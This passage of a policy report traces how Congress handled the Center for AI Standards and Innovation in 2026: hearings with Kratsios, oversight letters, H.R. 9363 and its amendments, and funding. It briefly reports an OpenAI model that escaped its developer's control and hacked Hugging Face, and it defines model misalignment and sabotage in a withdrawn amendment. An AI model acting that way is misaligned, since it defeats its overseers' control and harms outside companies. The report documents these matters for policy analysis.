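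The hearing does not show that Democrats approved of the new mission. Each member had five minutes for questions, and several used the time for other urgent matters. Lofgren, for instance, used hers on sexual images generated by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. A member who disliked the removal of "safety" might have thought it more useful to protect the office than to argue about its title. Praise at a hearing also does not commit a member to a vote or to funding. Members could submit written questions for another ten days, so the spoken record may be incomplete.

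### The July hearing

The full committee questioned Kratsios again on July 22, 2026, this time about the fiscal 2027 budget. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte asked whether the center had enough money. Kratsios answered more directly than he had in January, saying, "I think CAISI can certainly benefit from more resources." He said skilled testers could earn far more at private companies, so the center needed money to attract them for temporary "tours of duty".

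Obernolte thought the center would eventually need about $100 million a year, five times what his own bill would authorize. OpenAI had disclosed that week that it lost control of one of its models, which hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte said the incident underscored "the urgency of CAISI's mission". Lutnick's list had not included system autonomy, but Obernolte, the center's main Republican supporter in the House, was now using an example of it to argue for more money.

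Complaints about NIST's funding are a poor guide to opinions of the center, because the administration's budget under discussion requested more money for CAISI while cutting NIST as a whole by $993 million, or 54%. About $663 million of that cut would come from dropping one-time projects that Congress had added the year before. The remaining cut of roughly $330 million is close to the one Stevens had attacked in January, and more than half of it would come from ending the manufacturing program she had defended.

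Lofgren again did not mention the center in her opening statement that day, *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Hearing on OSTP's FY2027 Research Priorities* (Lofgren, 2026). She attacked the government's ownership stakes in companies and its treatment of the National Science Foundation. FedScoop's account of the hearing does not mention the departure of CAISI's director, Chris Fall, which Stanciuc (2026) had reported the day before in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

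### Oversight letters later in 2026

Two members of Congress outside the committee asked more pointed questions about how the administration was running the center. Senator Budd wrote in June about the reported halt to publication. In August, Representative Khanna asked Lutnick to justify three reported actions: removing two directors, deleting information about testing agreements, and blocking model assessments. He also asked how the department would measure the risks of Chinese models while CAISI had no permanent head, and requested answers by September 1. It is unclear whether Lutnick replied.

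Khanna complained that the administration was failing to carry out the mission it had set. He did not ask Lutnick to restore the old institute.

On October 16, Lofgren wrote to Lutnick that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests "in nearly two years" and had not produced a single document, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). She set a deadline of November 6. The announcement does not say whether any of the requests concerned CAISI, but it lists the energy and environment subcommittees as related, which suggests that most were about other parts of the department.

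In the minority, Lofgren could ask for documents but not issue a subpoena on her own. That was likely to change after the November elections. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026) described her as the committee's expected leader and quoted her saying it had "a lot to cover". On November 12 she told more than 30 companies, individuals and federal agencies to preserve their records, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026). The passages she released cover agency records in general, including messages on personal devices and encrypted apps, and do not mention CAISI.

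## What the committee voted and what Congress funded

The House Science Committee has approved two bills to establish the office in law, the first in September 2024 and the second on June 25, 2026, by a vote of 29–0. Neither had become law by early December 2026. Congress still funded the office at about $10 million a year for three years, which it could do because a program doesn't need its own law to receive money.

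### The 2024 bill

Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored the first bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, and Lofgren joined them. The committee approved it by voice vote (Hendrix, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*, 2024). The bill would have set up a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability to study the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. According to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, the Center for AI Policy and the lobbying group ARI endorsed it.

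Members of both parties had therefore chosen a name without "safety" almost nine months before Lutnick did, while Biden was still president, though they kept the word in the center's purpose. Their earlier choice makes it less surprising that no member objected to the new name at the January 2026 hearing.

The bill went no further. Obernolte and Lieu also led the House's bipartisan AI task force, which published its report that December, weeks before a new Congress began. Lofgren (2026) said in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* that the task force and the committee had explored AI's challenges and opportunities in depth.

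### A draft that also blocked state laws

Members of Congress tried again in 2026 with several bills. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in February, has a section on CAISI, as does the American Leadership in AI Act, a House bill from April. The House bill keeps Lutnick's name for the center but, according to Bill Sponsor's copy of the text, would have it evaluate the "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety" of AI systems.

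The most ambitious attempt came on June 4, when Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Its text on CAISI came from the Senate bill, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would also give the center a part in regulation. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire outside auditors to check their compliance. CAISI would license the auditors and receive their reports, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

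The same draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though states could still regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites California's law on disclosing training data as an example of a law the draft would block. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the laws on frontier AI safety in California, New York and Illinois, and would let state attorneys general enforce the new federal standards.

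Most of the criticism was about the block on state laws. ARI's Brad Carson, who had welcomed CAISI in 2025, called it a "generational mistake". Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Other Republicans worried that the new rules for developers would slow innovation. None of these objections was about the center itself.

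Two weeks later, on June 18, Obernolte introduced a separate bill on the center, H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. Babin and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, were among the original sponsors. The bill would stop states and other governments from regulating a company with information the company gave the center, but it would not block any state law.

### What H.R. 9363 would do

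At the markup, the session where members amend a bill and vote on it, Obernolte offered a substitute, which replaces a bill's whole text. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. "Security" would replace "Standards" in the name, leaving the initials unchanged. The drafters may have chosen the new name late, because their entry for the law's table of contents still has the old one. The word "safety" does not appear in the substitute.

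The table compares Lutnick's June 2025 list with the bill after the committee amended it.

| Subject | Lutnick's list | H.R. 9363 as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| National security tests | Unclassified; cyber, biological and chemical risks named | Classified or unclassified; adds radiological and nuclear risks |
| AI that does AI research | Absent | A risk to test for, where practicable |
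| Interpretability | Absent | Part of the work on standards and testing |
| Adversaries' AI | Capabilities, adoption, backdoors, foreign influence | Capabilities, vulnerabilities, "malign foreign activity" |
| Foreign regulation | Oppose "burdensome" rules | Absent |
| Similar institutes abroad | Absent | May share information and exchange staff, except with adversaries |
| Civil rights and bias | Absent | Absent |

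The testing program is much the same in both. The largest differences are in foreign policy. The bill leaves out the campaign against other countries' AI rules and allows the cooperation with allied institutes that Lutnick had omitted. It also gives the center's director a place in any White House process on AI policy and direct access to the National Security Council.

All company participation would remain voluntary. A developer could refuse to sign an agreement, and the bill gives the director no "regulatory, rule-making, or enforcement authority". The House Science Committee promoted these limits as preserving NIST's nonregulatory role. They are the main difference from the June 4 draft, which would have had CAISI license auditors and required large developers to hire them.

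The bill would let the Commerce Secretary hire whatever ordinary staff the center needed, plus up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules. The experts could be paid up to the vice president's salary. That is far less than leading AI companies offer, but it would help with the recruiting problem that Kratsios described in July.

Obernolte had argued in January that the center's long-term work needed continuity. His bill would provide some, since a later secretary could not abolish the center or delete its duties without Congress. But the section would expire five years after becoming law. The secretary would appoint the director, and nothing in the text would prevent the secretary from removing one. Under the bill, the director "may" release an evaluation when appropriate but would not have to, so the bill would not have prevented the halt to publication that the press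 had reported about two weeks before the markup.

The substitute made some substantial changes to the bill, although the committee described them in its summary as "conforming and technical changes". An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), dated June 16, concentrated on "covered frontier systems". The substitute covers any AI system with national or economic security implications and leaves the center to define those implications with other agencies. It also drops a requirement to publish the standards and guidelines the center helps develop. The broader scope fits Kratsios's complaint that evaluators paid too much attention to a few frontier models, though there is no direct evidence that he asked for the change.

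### The amendments

The committee adopted three amendments to the substitute by voice vote, all from Democrats. Foster's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) added standards for testing AI agents, which he had asked Kratsios about in January. Foushee's amendment (2026) added testing that advances the explainability and interpretability of AI systems.

The third amendment matters most for comparing the bill with Lutnick's list. In January, Whitesides had asked Kratsios what the government would do about AI that builds better AI. In June, Whitesides (2026) included "autonomous artificial intelligence research and development" among the risks that the center's voluntary tests should cover, "as considered practicable and appropriate". That qualifier gives the director wide discretion not to test for it. Even so, the committee agreed, without a recorded objection,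 to restore part of "system autonomy", which Lutnick had left out.

Members withdrew the other four amendments, according to the House Science Committee's record of the markup. The committee describes Foushee's amendment as adding child safety assessments, but it would also have added "model misalignment" and "model sabotage" to the threats that the center must address. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and sabotage here probably means a model deliberately undermining the work it is given. The amendment was the clearest attempt to restore the old institute's concern with what AI might do by itself. The record gives no reason for Foushee's withdrawal, and the objection may have been to the child safety provisions or to another part of the amendment.

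Obernolte withdrew two amendments to his own bill. One would have raised the center's authorized funding from $20 million to $100 million a year, and the other would have removed the limit of 15 special hires. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that he called $20 million "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities but said nobody yet knew the right amount or the right number of experts. He expected to have a better idea when the bill was ready for the House floor.

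Babin also favored more money, but he wanted to authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". He did not say who might object to a larger sum. FedScoop later reported that Lofgren would have supported the $100 million amendment. She withdrew her own amendment, which the committee's record describes only as authorizing appropriations and "reimbursement of loans".

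### How much the unanimous vote means

The vote is good evidence that the committee's Democrats were willing to write most of the center's 2025 testing mission into law. Lofgren called the bill "critical legislation" and the center "a bipartisan initiative to measure risks of advanced AI systems". Neither she nor any other Democrat made restoring the old name a condition of support.

It is weaker evidence that they preferred the new mission, because the committee tends to settle disagreements before it votes. Lofgren said at the 2024 markup that members had worked to reach a consensus on every bill and amendment. In 2026, Luz Rivas of California complained that the majority had threatened to pull a separate bill on data centers if she offered an amendment. Other bills that day drew 35 votes, so some members also missed the vote on the center.

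The committee used other bills to address some of the subjects missing from Lutnick's list. It voted 35–0 for the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, which would direct NIST to support standards for authenticating digital content, including AI-generated content. The AI Safety Institute had done this work before June 2025. The committee also voted 29–0 for a bill that would create a voluntary program at NIST for reporting flaws in AI systems, including safety problems. Both bills assign the work to NIST as a whole, so members who wanted the old mission back did not have to restore all of it through H.R. 9363.

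### Authorized money and real money

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30. This was the same amount as in each of the previous two years, even though the president and the center's name and mission changed during that time.

| Source | Amount per year | Years | Total | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 law | Up to $10 million | 1 | $10 million | Appropriation |
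| President's request | $27 million | 1 (2027) | $27 million | Request to Congress |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | 6 (2027–2032) | $120 million | Proposed authorization |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million | 6 (2027–2032) | $600 million | Proposed authorization |
| June 4 draft | $100 million | 3 (2027–2029) | $300 million | Proposed authorization |

Only the first row shows money the center could spend. An authorization sets out what a program may do and, usually, how much Congress may give it. The money comes from an appropriation, which different committees write each year. If H.R. 9363 became law, CAISI's budget would not rise until Congress also passed an appropriation, which could provide less than $20 million or nothing.

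An authorization can still affect a budget because the center's supporters can cite its figure and House rules let a member object to spending above it, although the House often waives those rules. The committee's $20 million ceiling for fiscal 2027 is lower than the $27 million Trump requested and less than a quarter of IFP's $84 million estimate for the Action Plan's "AI readiness" tasks. Unless Obernolte and Babin raise the ceiling as they promised, the bill could make it slightly harder to fund the center at the level Trump requested.

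The $120 million total is also a little misleading. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, it would expire at the end of 2031, about three months into the last fiscal year it covers.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The House had not voted on H.R. 9363 by mid-September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills approved by committees that summer had reached the floor, and there is no sign of a vote on this one since. The Senate's Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act is a separate bill that covers some of the same ground, and there is no sign that the Senate has passed it.

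On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan moved the regulatory part of their June draft into another bill, the FRONTIER Act. The act includes a national standard on transparency, audits and reporting, intended to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In late August, Subramanyam, a cosponsor, was still asking for a September markup (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Keeping the two bills separate lets members support the center without taking a position on state laws.

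The annual defense bill offered another route, because Congress passes one nearly every year and often attaches unrelated measures. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which H.R. 9363 would amend, became law this way. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the new defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Houchin, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed that the Pentagon consult the head of CAISI when building highly secure data centers. It is unclear whether the House adopted her amendment, which would not have written the center into law anyway.

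Congress had not settled the center's fiscal 2027 budget either. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five funding bills on November 12, including one that would provide about $81 billion in all for Commerce, Justice and science agencies. The House and Senate still had to agree on final amounts. A stopgap law was funding the government through December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws generally continue the previous year's rate of spending, so CAISI was probably still operating on about $10 million a year.

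H.R. 9363 will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and the committee would have to vote again. The 2024 bill lapsed this way, as did four others from the same markup that the committee approved again in June 2026. Democrats will hold the majority in both chambers in January, so they will decide whether to bring the bill back and could add the child safety and misalignment provisions that Foushee withdrew.
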